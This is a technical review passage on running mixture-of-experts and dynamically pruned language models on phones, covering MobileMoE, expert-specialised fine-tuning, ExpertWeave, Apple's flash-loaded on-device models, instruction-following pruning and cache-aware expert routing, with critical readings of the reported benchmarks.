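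Prefill is faster because each token passes through fewer weights, which means less computation. Decoding is faster because the processor reads only the active weights from DRAM for each new token, about 0.14 GB for MobileMoE-S compared with about 0.55 GB for MobileLLM-Pro. Chen and colleagues had to write their own software to reach these speeds, because existing phone software had no efficient routine for experts. Their software sorts the prompt's tokens by expert, so that each expert can process all its tokens in one batch.

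The MobileMoE paper describes the two models as similarly accurate, with average scores across 14 tests of 44.0 for MobileMoE-S and 45.5 for MobileLLM-Pro after quantisation. But this version of MobileLLM-Pro had not been trained to follow instructions, and it scored only 4.1 on GSM8K, compared with 40.8 for MobileMoE-S. On the other 13 tests, MobileLLM-Pro is ahead by an average of 4.5 points. MobileMoE-S therefore gains part of its speed by giving up accuracy.

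### Do the experts divide up the subjects?

If each expert handled its own subject, a mixture of experts might be able to learn a new specialism by changing only some of its experts. Chen and colleagues plotted how often MobileMoE-S uses each expert for code, mathematics and general knowledge. The model used different sets of experts for the three kinds of text, and it used more experts for mathematics than for the other two. The plots cover only the smallest model, and Chen and colleagues give no measure of how much the sets overlap.

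The MobileMoE paper also did not fine-tune a finished model on one domain or test it on text far from its training data. The closest evidence comes from instruction-tuning MobileMoE-L on a broad set of examples, which raised its GSM8K score from 55.7 to 77.6 but lowered its DROP score from 64.7 to 50.1. The fall may partly reflect a change in how the model words its answers, but having many experts did not prevent it.

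In other models, routers seem to sort text more by words than by subject. In OLMoE, one expert in the first layer received nearly all the tokens from scientific papers on arXiv, although an even division would have sent it 12.5%. General web text was spread much more evenly. Looking at individual words, Muennighoff and colleagues found one expert that handled religious terms, another that handled words for family members and a third that handled letters from non-Latin alphabets. Scientific papers have a distinctive vocabulary, so sorting by words can look like sorting by subject. *OpenMoE* (2024) similarly found that many tokens went to the same few experts regardless of context.

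The division is weaker still in some models. *ReMoE* (2024) describes a small model with eight ordinary experts, most of which were used about equally often in every domain. *RouterInterp* (2026) found little division by broad domain in gpt-oss-20b, a larger model from OpenAI. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) found that each domain used some experts more heavily than they were used overall, but these experts also served other domains. Load balancing may contribute to this weak division, since it pushes the router to use all experts about equally.

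Two experiments on models with the same design, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, reached opposite conclusions about whether different tasks use different experts. The design has 16 billion parameters, and each token uses six routed experts per layer. *Let the Expert Stick to His Last* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared the six most-used experts for tasks such as mathematics, programming, legal judgments in Chinese and translation from Cherokee, and found that different tasks had almost none in common. *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared nine subject areas from MMLU and found an average overlap of 0.87, measured as the number of experts two subjects shared divided by the number that either used, so two subjects typically shared five or six of their top six.

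The choice of text probably explains much of the difference. Python code and Cherokee have few tokens in common, while English exam questions on physics and law share most of theirs. Wang, Xu and colleagues also recorded which experts the router selected only at the last token of each question. If the questions all ended with the same words, as multiple-choice prompts often do, the router would tend to select the same experts for every subject. A new language or output format is therefore likely to get separate experts, but a new subject in ordinary English won't necessarily.

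### Training only the experts a task uses

Wang, Chen and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company DeepSeek, used the division they had found to limit what fine-tuning changes. Their method, expert-specialised fine-tuning, runs about 131,000 tokens of the new task's training data through the model and calculates, for each layer, what share of the router's choices went to each expert. It then selects experts, starting with the most used, until their shares total at least 20%. If the top three have shares of 8%, 7% and 6%, those three are enough. A variant ranks the experts by the average weight the router gives them.

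Training changes only the selected experts. The routers, attention matrices, shared experts and all other experts stay frozen. Tokens can still go to any expert, so the fine-tuned model combines updated experts with frozen ones. For most tasks and layers, the method trained 5–15% of the experts.

The researchers tested this on six tasks, with one model per task. They trained each model once with replay, in which half the examples came from the model's earlier instruction training, and once without. The general score is the average over seven tests of knowledge, common sense and instruction following.

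| Training | New tasks, with replay | General, with replay | New tasks, no replay | General, no replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.6 | 62.4 | 33.6 | 62.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 51.0 | 58.8 | 52.7 | 58.5 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 44.9 | 59.1 | 47.1 | 55.0 |
| Selected experts, by share | 49.4 | 61.5 | 50.0 | 62.3 |
| Selected experts, by weight | 50.2 | 60.6 | 49.7 | 62.2 |

Without replay, training the selected experts preserved almost all general ability and gave most of the improvement of full fine-tuning. The methods differed even more in how much the models lost on abilities unrelated to the new task. After the models learned one of the four narrower tasks, such as summarising phone calls, their average score on mathematics and programming fell from 40.5 to 31.5 with full fine-tuning and to 28.1 with LoRA, but only to 39.7 with selected experts.

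These are some of the best retention results for any method in this field, but it's not clear that the choice of experts produced them. Wang, Chen and colleagues used a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ for their own method, 3 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning and 1 × 10⁻⁴ for LoRA. They picked these rates through a search, but Joshi and colleagues have since shown how much forgetting a lower rate can prevent. Full fine-tuning might have retained much more at 1 × 10⁻⁵.

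In a further test, the researchers replaced the selected experts with the same number of random ones. The average on the new tasks fell by 2.8 points compared with selection by share and by 4.4 points compared with selection by weight, so the selection helps the model learn. Much of the drop came from Cherokee translation, the task with the most unusual vocabulary. The researchers do not report general scores for the random experts, so it is unclear whether the selection also protects old abilities or whether changing any small part of the model would protect them equally well.

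Tests of other combinations suggest that freezing the shared parts helps preserve general ability. Training the shared experts along with the selected ones lowered the general score from 61.5 to 60.7, and also training the attention matrices and other shared weights lowered it to 60.3. Every token passes through these parts, so changing them affects all text. All the results come from one model, which is too large for a phone at about 8 GB with 4-bit weights.

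### ExpertWeave: several specialised versions on one base

A model fine-tuned in this way differs from its base only in the selected experts, so several versions can share everything else. *ExpertWeave* (Shi, Sadri and colleagues, 2025) presents a system from Huawei that does this on servers. The system keeps in memory the base model, the changed experts of every version, and a table for each layer that lists where each version's experts are. If the router picks experts 5 and 12 for a request to a legal version whose training changed only expert 12, the system uses the base model's expert 5 and the legal version's expert 12. It can process requests to different versions in the same batch.

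The number of changed experts varies by layer and by task. Across ten versions of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the average ranged from 3.9 to 9.5 per layer, and one layer had 13. Reserving memory for 13 in every layer of every version would use 51% more than necessary. ExpertWeave reserves addresses for all 13 but assigns physical memory only to the experts that exist.

On an accelerator chip with 64 GB of memory, two complete 16-bit versions used 58.6 GB, leaving no room for a third. ExpertWeave ran three versions, with room left for a KV cache of 477,000 tokens. With up to 20 versions on eight chips, it was 4–11% slower than the base model alone.

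Shi and colleagues tested two versions on the tasks they were trained for. Both scored the same as they did as complete models, 62.3 in mathematics and 78.8 in recognising what a user wants. They did not test general ability. A request can go to the unchanged base model, but every request has to name the version to use, so ExpertWeave needs an external router, as a collection of LoRA adapters does.

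On a phone, the changed experts would take up more space than typical LoRA adapters. Each small expert in MobileMoE-L has 2.46 million weights. If a developer trained six of the 60 in each layer, one version would have 472 million changed weights and take 0.24 GB at 4 bits. Ten versions would need 2.4 GB of flash, nearly as much as the model itself. For MobileMoE-S, ten versions would take 0.53 GB. DRAM use doesn't have to rise, because the changed experts can replace the originals while that version runs.

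A developer who needs a model for only one task could instead delete experts. *Task-Specific Expert Pruning for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2022) describes keeping and fine-tuning only the expert that matters most for a task, which preserved most of the full mixture's benefit on that task. Deleting the other experts frees the memory they used, but also removes any abilities that depended on them.

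## Apple's on-device models: task adapters and experts loaded from flash

MobileMoE must hold all its experts in DRAM, although each token uses only a few. Apple has built a larger model that stays in flash and loads only some of its experts into DRAM for each prompt. Apple's devices previously ran a smaller dense model, with adapters to specialise it for different tasks.

### A 3-billion-parameter model at 2 bits per weight

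Apple introduced its AI features, called Apple Intelligence, in 2024. It fine-tuned the models behind them for tasks such as refining text, summarising notifications and taking actions in apps. The technical report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (Apple, 2025) describes the next on-device model, a dense model with about 3 billion parameters.

Apple stores most of this model's weights at 2 bits each, so they take about 0.75 GB, half as much as at 4 bits. Two bits can represent only four values. Apple uses −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, multiplied by a scale that the model learns in training. With a scale of 0.02, each of these weights becomes −0.03, −0.01, 0.01 or 0.03.

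The layers also share a KV cache. The first 62.5% compute keys and values, and the rest reuse them. This makes the cache 37.5% smaller, and storing it at 8 bits instead of 16 halves what remains, leaving 31% of the usual size. The later layers can skip the prompt, so the first token arrives about 37.5% sooner.

Compression lowered the model's accuracy, even though Apple applied the rounding during training and added LoRA adapters to recover what was lost. The MMLU score fell from 67.8 to 64.4 and the instruction-following score from 85.1 to 82.3. Apple compared the uncompressed version with other small models, and it beat Qwen 2.5 3B on MMLU by 67.8 to 66.4. The compressed version is 2 points behind Qwen on that test, though Qwen would presumably lose points at 2 bits too.

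### Adapters for Apple's features and for other apps

Apple's features used this model through adapters. The company found that better general training of the base model improved all the features, so even specialised features depended on general ability. Apple included safety examples in the adapters' training data and used separate guard models to intercept harmful requests. If an adapter weakened the model's refusals, as fine-tuning did in Choudhari and Singh's booking assistants, the guard models would still work.

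Developers could train their own adapters. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* recommends 100 to 1,000 examples for a basic task and at least 5,000 for a complex one. Each adapter had rank 32 and took up about 160 MB of flash, more than a fifth of the size of the model's weights.

Each adapter worked with only one version of the base model. Apple changed the base model while the training software was still in testing, so early users had to retrain almost at once. The company told developers to try prompts and software tools first, and to test any adapter for safety and for quality on its own task. It did not suggest checking what else the adapter changed. This omission matters less when only one app uses the adapter, but Apple's example settings include a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻³, ten times the rate Wang, Chen and colleagues chose for LoRA, though Apple advised developers to adjust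 it.

The last release of the training software does not work with iOS 27 or Apple's other version 27 systems. According to a reply in the forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*, Apple no longer supports adapters as of OS 27. The reply gave no reason. Developers can still shape the system model's behaviour with prompts and tools, but those who need a fine-tuned model have to supply a separate one, which takes up additional flash and DRAM.

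### Twenty billion parameters in flash

In June 2026, Apple announced a third generation of models, developed with Google. According to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, an Apple vice-president said the company had used distillation rather than simply adopting Google's Gemini. The family includes AFM 3 Core, another dense model with 3 billion parameters, and AFM 3 Core Advanced, which runs only on Apple's most capable devices. Core Advanced has 20 billion parameters and uses 1 to 4 billion at a time, depending on the feature.

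Core Advanced is stored entirely in flash. When a prompt arrives, a small dense part of the model processes it and selects a fixed set of experts. The software copies these experts into DRAM and joins them to shared weights that are always active. Together they work like an ordinary dense model and start generating the answer. During generation, the model periodically selects experts again, and the software loads any that are not already in DRAM. A large proportion of the active weights are shared, so each change of experts moves less data.

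In *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, Simon (2026) recorded the file reads, memory use and power use of Core Advanced on a MacBook Pro. The expert file takes up 4.95 GB of flash, or 2 bits for each of the 20 billion parameters. The model selected experts about every 32 tokens. Two seconds after a long request, the model was using 1.3 GiB of memory and its separate safety models were using another 0.7 GiB.

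An open model of the same class used about 15 GiB of memory. Leaving experts in flash probably explains only part of that difference, because all of Core Advanced would fit in about 5 GB at 2 bits per parameter. Even 5 GB would fill a generous memory budget on a phone, leaving no room for the KV cache.

Simon also found that Apple still uses adapters itself. When an app calls the model through the public interface, the device loads the base model with a small adapter made for that interface, which has 28.7 MiB of changeable weights. Apple's catalogue lists draft models for 135 uses, which speed up generation by predicting a few tokens ahead. Apple's own text features therefore probably have adapters too, but Simon labels this an assumption. Apple's announcement mentions adapters only for its image model, which runs on servers.

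### Instruction-Following Pruning

Core Advanced builds on a method from *Instruction-Following Pruning for Large Language Models* (Hou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Apple and the University of California, Santa Barbara. The method selects which weights to leave out based on the prompt, whereas pruning normally removes the same weights permanently.

They prune the feed-forward blocks. In simplified form, such a block computes

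W₂ · (m ⊙ σ(W₁x)),

where x is the token's internal numbers, σ is a non-linear function and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The mask m has one entry for each of the block's internal units. Suppose four units give 0.8, 0.1, −0.5 and 0.3, and the mask is 1, 0, 1, 0. Only the 0.8 and the −0.5 reach W₂. The device can then leave out the row of W₁ and the column of W₂ that belong to each switched-off unit.

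The version with 9 billion parameters has 56 layers of 24,576 units each, and the mask keeps 6,656 (27%) of the units in each layer. About 3 billion parameters remain active, including the attention weights, which every prompt uses.

A second, smaller language model with 302 million parameters chooses the mask. It reads the prompt, and two added layers turn its representation of the last token into nearly 1.4 million scores, one for each unit in every layer of the main model. With those two layers, the predictor has about 480 million parameters, which are not included in the 3 billion figure.

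The researchers convert each layer's scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 6,656, then set all but the 6,656 largest to zero. The remaining numbers change smoothly with the scores, so the training program can calculate how a small change in a score affects the loss, and can train the predictor and the main model together. Simply picking the highest scores would not allow this calculation.

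In the first stage of this joint training, the program cuts ordinary text into chunks of equal length. The predictor reads chunk k and chooses a mask m⁽ᵏ⁾, and the main model uses that mask to predict chunk k + 1. The loss is

− Σₖ Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁, m⁽ᵏ⁾),

where the inner sum covers the tokens of chunk k + 1. The predictor thus learns to choose weights for text it has not yet seen. Core Advanced has to do the same each time it reselects experts partway through an answer.

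The second stage uses several million pairs of prompts and answers, with the mask chosen from the prompt. In a test on the model with 6 billion parameters, skipping the first stage lowered the GSM8K mathematics score from 61.3 to 50.9 and the MMLU score from 59.3 to 55.2.

### What the pruned models could do

Hou and colleagues compared the pruned model with ordinary dense models of 3 and 9 billion parameters.

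| Test | Dense 3B | 9B pruned to 3B | Dense 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (average of three tests) | 34.3 | 42.0 | 44.2 |
| Tool planning | 25.2 | 45.4 | 46.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 69.3 | 72.0 | 75.4 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 61.8 | 65.5 | 67.8 |
| Common sense and science (average of seven tests) | 69.9 | 71.1 | 73.8 |

The pruned model closed 78% of the gap between the dense models in programming, but only about 30% in common sense and science. The comparison is fairly strict because the dense 3B model had trained on 9 trillion tokens, and the 9B model on 5 trillion before pruning. Starting from 12 billion parameters instead of 9 billion added only small gains in most areas, such as 0.6 points on MMLU.

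The masks differed by subject, especially in the later layers. Prompts about mathematics and physics switched on many of the same units, as did prompts about computer science and programming, while history and law used others. The division was clearer than researchers have found in some token-level mixtures of experts, perhaps because the predictor processes the whole prompt before it selects units. Some of the similarity within each subject may be due to solved examples, which appeared at the start of many test prompts and may have been shared by prompts from the same test.

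A single mask can also be used for a whole task. The researchers wrote one instruction per task, such as to act as an expert Python programmer, and used the resulting mask for every question in that test. The 9B model's programming average fell from 42.0 to 40.6, and the 12B model's rose from 43.0 to 43.3. Outside programming, the 9B model's largest loss was on history questions, from 78.0 to 74.7. A developer could use such a mask like an adapter, without extra training or extra weights to store. However, the mask can only select abilities that the full model already has.

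The tests provide little evidence about unfamiliar requests. They covered well-known kinds of task, and the training data included 800,000 examples from FLAN, the collection that also supplied LORAUTER's tasks. During training on conversations, the mask depended only on the user's first message. If a chat moves from holiday plans to programming, that message is a poor guide to the weights needed for later answers. Core Advanced's periodic reselection should help, but Apple has published no test of it.

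### How fast flash can deliver experts

Apple says it does not choose experts token by token because of the bandwidth between flash and DRAM. Li, Bian and colleagues (2026), who propose a new kind of phone memory in *NORMAL*, calculate the maximum speed of large mixture-of-experts models whose weights are all in flash. At 4 bits per weight, models with 3 to 17 billion active parameters must read 1.5 to 8.5 GB from flash for each token, so their maximum speed in tokens per second is the bandwidth divided by that amount.

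| Active parameters | Data per token | From flash, at 10.8 GB/s | From DRAM, at 153.6 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 1.5 GB | 7.2 tokens/s | 102 tokens/s |
| 17 billion | 8.5 GB | 1.3 tokens/s | 18 tokens/s |

The flash speed applies to the newest phone storage, but current phones can be less than half as fast. Reading a bit from flash also takes more than six times the energy of reading it from DRAM.

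Apple's model is smaller than these and more heavily compressed. It has 4 billion active parameters at 2 bits each, so reading them all from flash for every token would mean reading 1 GB each time, which would limit it to about 11 tokens a second. The model instead chooses experts every 32 tokens, so the device loads them less often. Even if it replaced the full gigabyte each time, loading would take 0.09 seconds per 32 tokens. Generating those tokens at 40 tokens a second takes 0.8 seconds, so loading would add about 12%. The real delay should be smaller because the shared weights stay in DRAM.

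Hou and colleagues measured an even smaller delay of 0.11 seconds per prompt for choosing and loading the weights, and generation was as fast as with a dense 3B model. But they ran the test on a workstation graphics card, so the result does not show how long a phone would take to read the weights from flash.

In the same test, a token-level mixture of experts with 2.7 billion active parameters took 28.4 seconds to generate its answers, compared with 5.6 seconds for the pruned model. The test generated four answers at once. A dense model can read its weights once for all four, whereas a mixture of experts may need different experts for each. The difference would be smaller when generating one answer at a time, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with MobileMoE's high speed on phones.

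### Keeping popular experts in DRAM

Token-level routing reads less data from flash if many of the experts it needs are already in DRAM. If a fraction h of them are, the speed limit rises by a factor of 1/(1 − h), so a hit rate of 50% doubles the limit and a hit rate of 90% multiplies it by ten.

In *CECAR*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen 3 30B, which has 128 experts per layer and uses eight for each token. They ran it on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory, kept 24 experts per layer on the card and loaded the others from a solid-state drive. With the usual caching rule, which discards the expert that has gone unused the longest, the hit rate was 68% and the model generated 2.8 tokens a second. A perfect rule, with every future token known in advance, would have raised the hit rate only to 84% and the speed to about 5 tokens a second.

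CECAR therefore changes the routing as well. It raises the router's score z for each expert in the cache to

z + Δ · (1 − s/s_max),

where s is high for an expert that the model is unlikely to need soon, s_max is the highest such value in the cache, and Δ is the difference between the router's highest score and one further down its ranking. If Δ is 2 and s is a quarter of s_max, the expert gains 1.5. The expert least likely to be needed gains nothing. CECAR then picks the top eight and drops any that are neither in the cache nor among the first four. It weights the remaining experts by their original scores, so the bonus affects only which experts take part.

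The table compares CECAR with two earlier methods. DES skips experts with low weights whether or not they are in the cache, and MoCCE favours cached experts without predicting which ones the model will need again.

| Method | Hit rate | Tokens/s | HumanEval | MBPP | GPQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original routing | 68.3% | 2.8 | 67.7 | 64.4 | 36.7 | 56.7 |
| DES | 71.3% | 4.7 | 65.4 | 52.1 | 34.0 | 38.0 |
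| MoCCE | 92.3% | 8.6 | 67.5 | 61.8 | 38.0 | 55.3 |
| CECAR | 96.6% | 12.5 | 67.9 | 61.1 | 36.4 | 56.4 |

CECAR was 4.5 times as fast as the original routing and lost noticeable accuracy only on MBPP, a set of short programming problems. The model can evidently use a second-choice expert quite often without doing worse. Unlike Apple's method, CECAR works with existing models without retraining them.

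A cache can itself be too specialised. FlashMoE, an earlier system with the same first author, learns from sample text which experts to discard from the cache. It does not change the routing, so it does not affect accuracy, and its developers reported speeds up to 2.6 times those of simple caching rules. Kim and colleagues tested its rule both on trivia questions, the kind of text it had learned from, and on other kinds of text. The table gives the hit rates with 24 experts in the cache and unchanged routing.

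| Caching rule | Trivia | HumanEval | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the longest unused | 69.5% | 65.5% | 66.0% |
| FlashMoE | 73.2% | 44.8% | 46.2% |
| CECAR's rule | 73.6% | 68.4% | 69.6% |
| Perfect knowledge | 82.6% | 79.5% | 79.5% |

FlashMoE's rule did much worse than the simple one on programming and mathematics. It had learned which experts the model tends to use for trivia questions, and the model uses different ones for other subjects. CECAR's rule treats all experts alike and depends only on how recently and how often the model has used each one. On a phone, a caching rule like FlashMoE's would slow the model down on unfamiliar subjects without making its answers worse, so an accuracy test would not detect the problem.

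### A 177-billion-parameter model on an iPhone

*Millie 2* (Krause, 2026) took cache-aware routing much further. Millie 2 is a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 177 billion parameters and uses about 6.7 billion per token. Its file is 56.3 GB, but it runs on an iPhone 18 Pro with 12 GB of RAM.

Each layer has 512 experts and uses ten. The phone keeps 32 of them in RAM. While one layer is still computing, the software predicts which experts the next layer will need, adds a bonus to those already in RAM and starts loading the missing ones. The next layer's router can then choose only from the experts in RAM. Krause also trained the compressed model under these restrictions so that it could adjust to them.

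The bonus cut the median number of experts loaded per token from five per layer to one. Each expert takes about 1.9 MB, so loading all ten in all 48 layers would read 0.9 GB per token, while loading one per layer reads 90 MB.

Millie 2 reached 14.1 tokens a second in its fastest short run with these settings, and averaged 8.8 over an answer of 8,192 tokens. With the restricted choice of experts, its accuracy stayed close to the original model's. It solved 78.4% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 80.6% for the original, and 89.7% of those in LiveCodeBench, compared with 91.2%. The drop was larger on Terminal-Bench, a test of longer command-line tasks, from 73.0% to 68.5%. Most of these tests ran on graphics processors that imitated the phone's restrictions.

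Apple's objection to token-by-token loading therefore applies to standard routers, which ignore what is already in DRAM. But Millie 2 is much harder to run on a phone. It needs eleven times as much flash as Core Advanced, and on a laptop the same settings used up to 6.8 GiB of memory. An hour of continuous generation with a smaller version, which has 37 GB of weights, took the iPhone's battery from 75% to 40%. That may be acceptable for an occasional difficult task, but a phone's built-in assistant has to share the device with other apps all day.

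### What Apple has tested

Apple evaluated its new models mainly by asking people to compare answers. Raters preferred AFM 3 Core to the 2025 model on 45.6% of text prompts, preferred the 2025 model on 23.3%, and had no preference on the remaining 31.1%. Apple ran this test in four groups of languages.

Apple published only two results for Core Advanced, both for speech and both with 1 billion active parameters. Listeners rated its spoken voice 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.87 for Apple's existing system. In dictation, people preferred it on 44.7% of samples and the older system on 17.6%. Apple published no score for its written answers and no comparison of 1 billion active parameters with 4 billion, so the published results don't show how much the other 16 billion parameters improve its text.

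Simon gave Core Advanced and three open models the same 20 mathematics problems, and Core Advanced came last. It used about a third as much energy as the best of the open models. The sample is small, but the result fits Apple's advice to developers not to use the on-device model for basic mathematics, code or logical reasoning. Programming was among the areas where Hou and colleagues' pruned models had improved most, so their results are a poor guide to what Core Advanced can do.

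Apple has not reported how the model performs on subjects far from its training data, how often it selects unsuitable experts, or whether its adapters make it worse at anything. Preference tests against an older model would not reveal such losses unless the prompts included the affected subjects. Apple promised a technical report with benchmark results for later in the summer of 2026, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December. In late October, Simon noted that Apple had not published a model card, the usual summary of a model's design and limits.

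### Requests sent to Apple's servers

Apple runs larger models for requests that a device cannot handle. AFM 3 Cloud is for general use, and AFM 3 Cloud Pro is for complex reasoning and tasks that require several tools. Apple's *Foundation Models framework* gives an app one interface to the on-device model, Apple's server models and other companies' models, such as Claude and Gemini. According to Simon, the app has to choose the server model itself rather than rely on the system to pass on difficult requests, so its developer must judge in advance which requests are too hard for the device.
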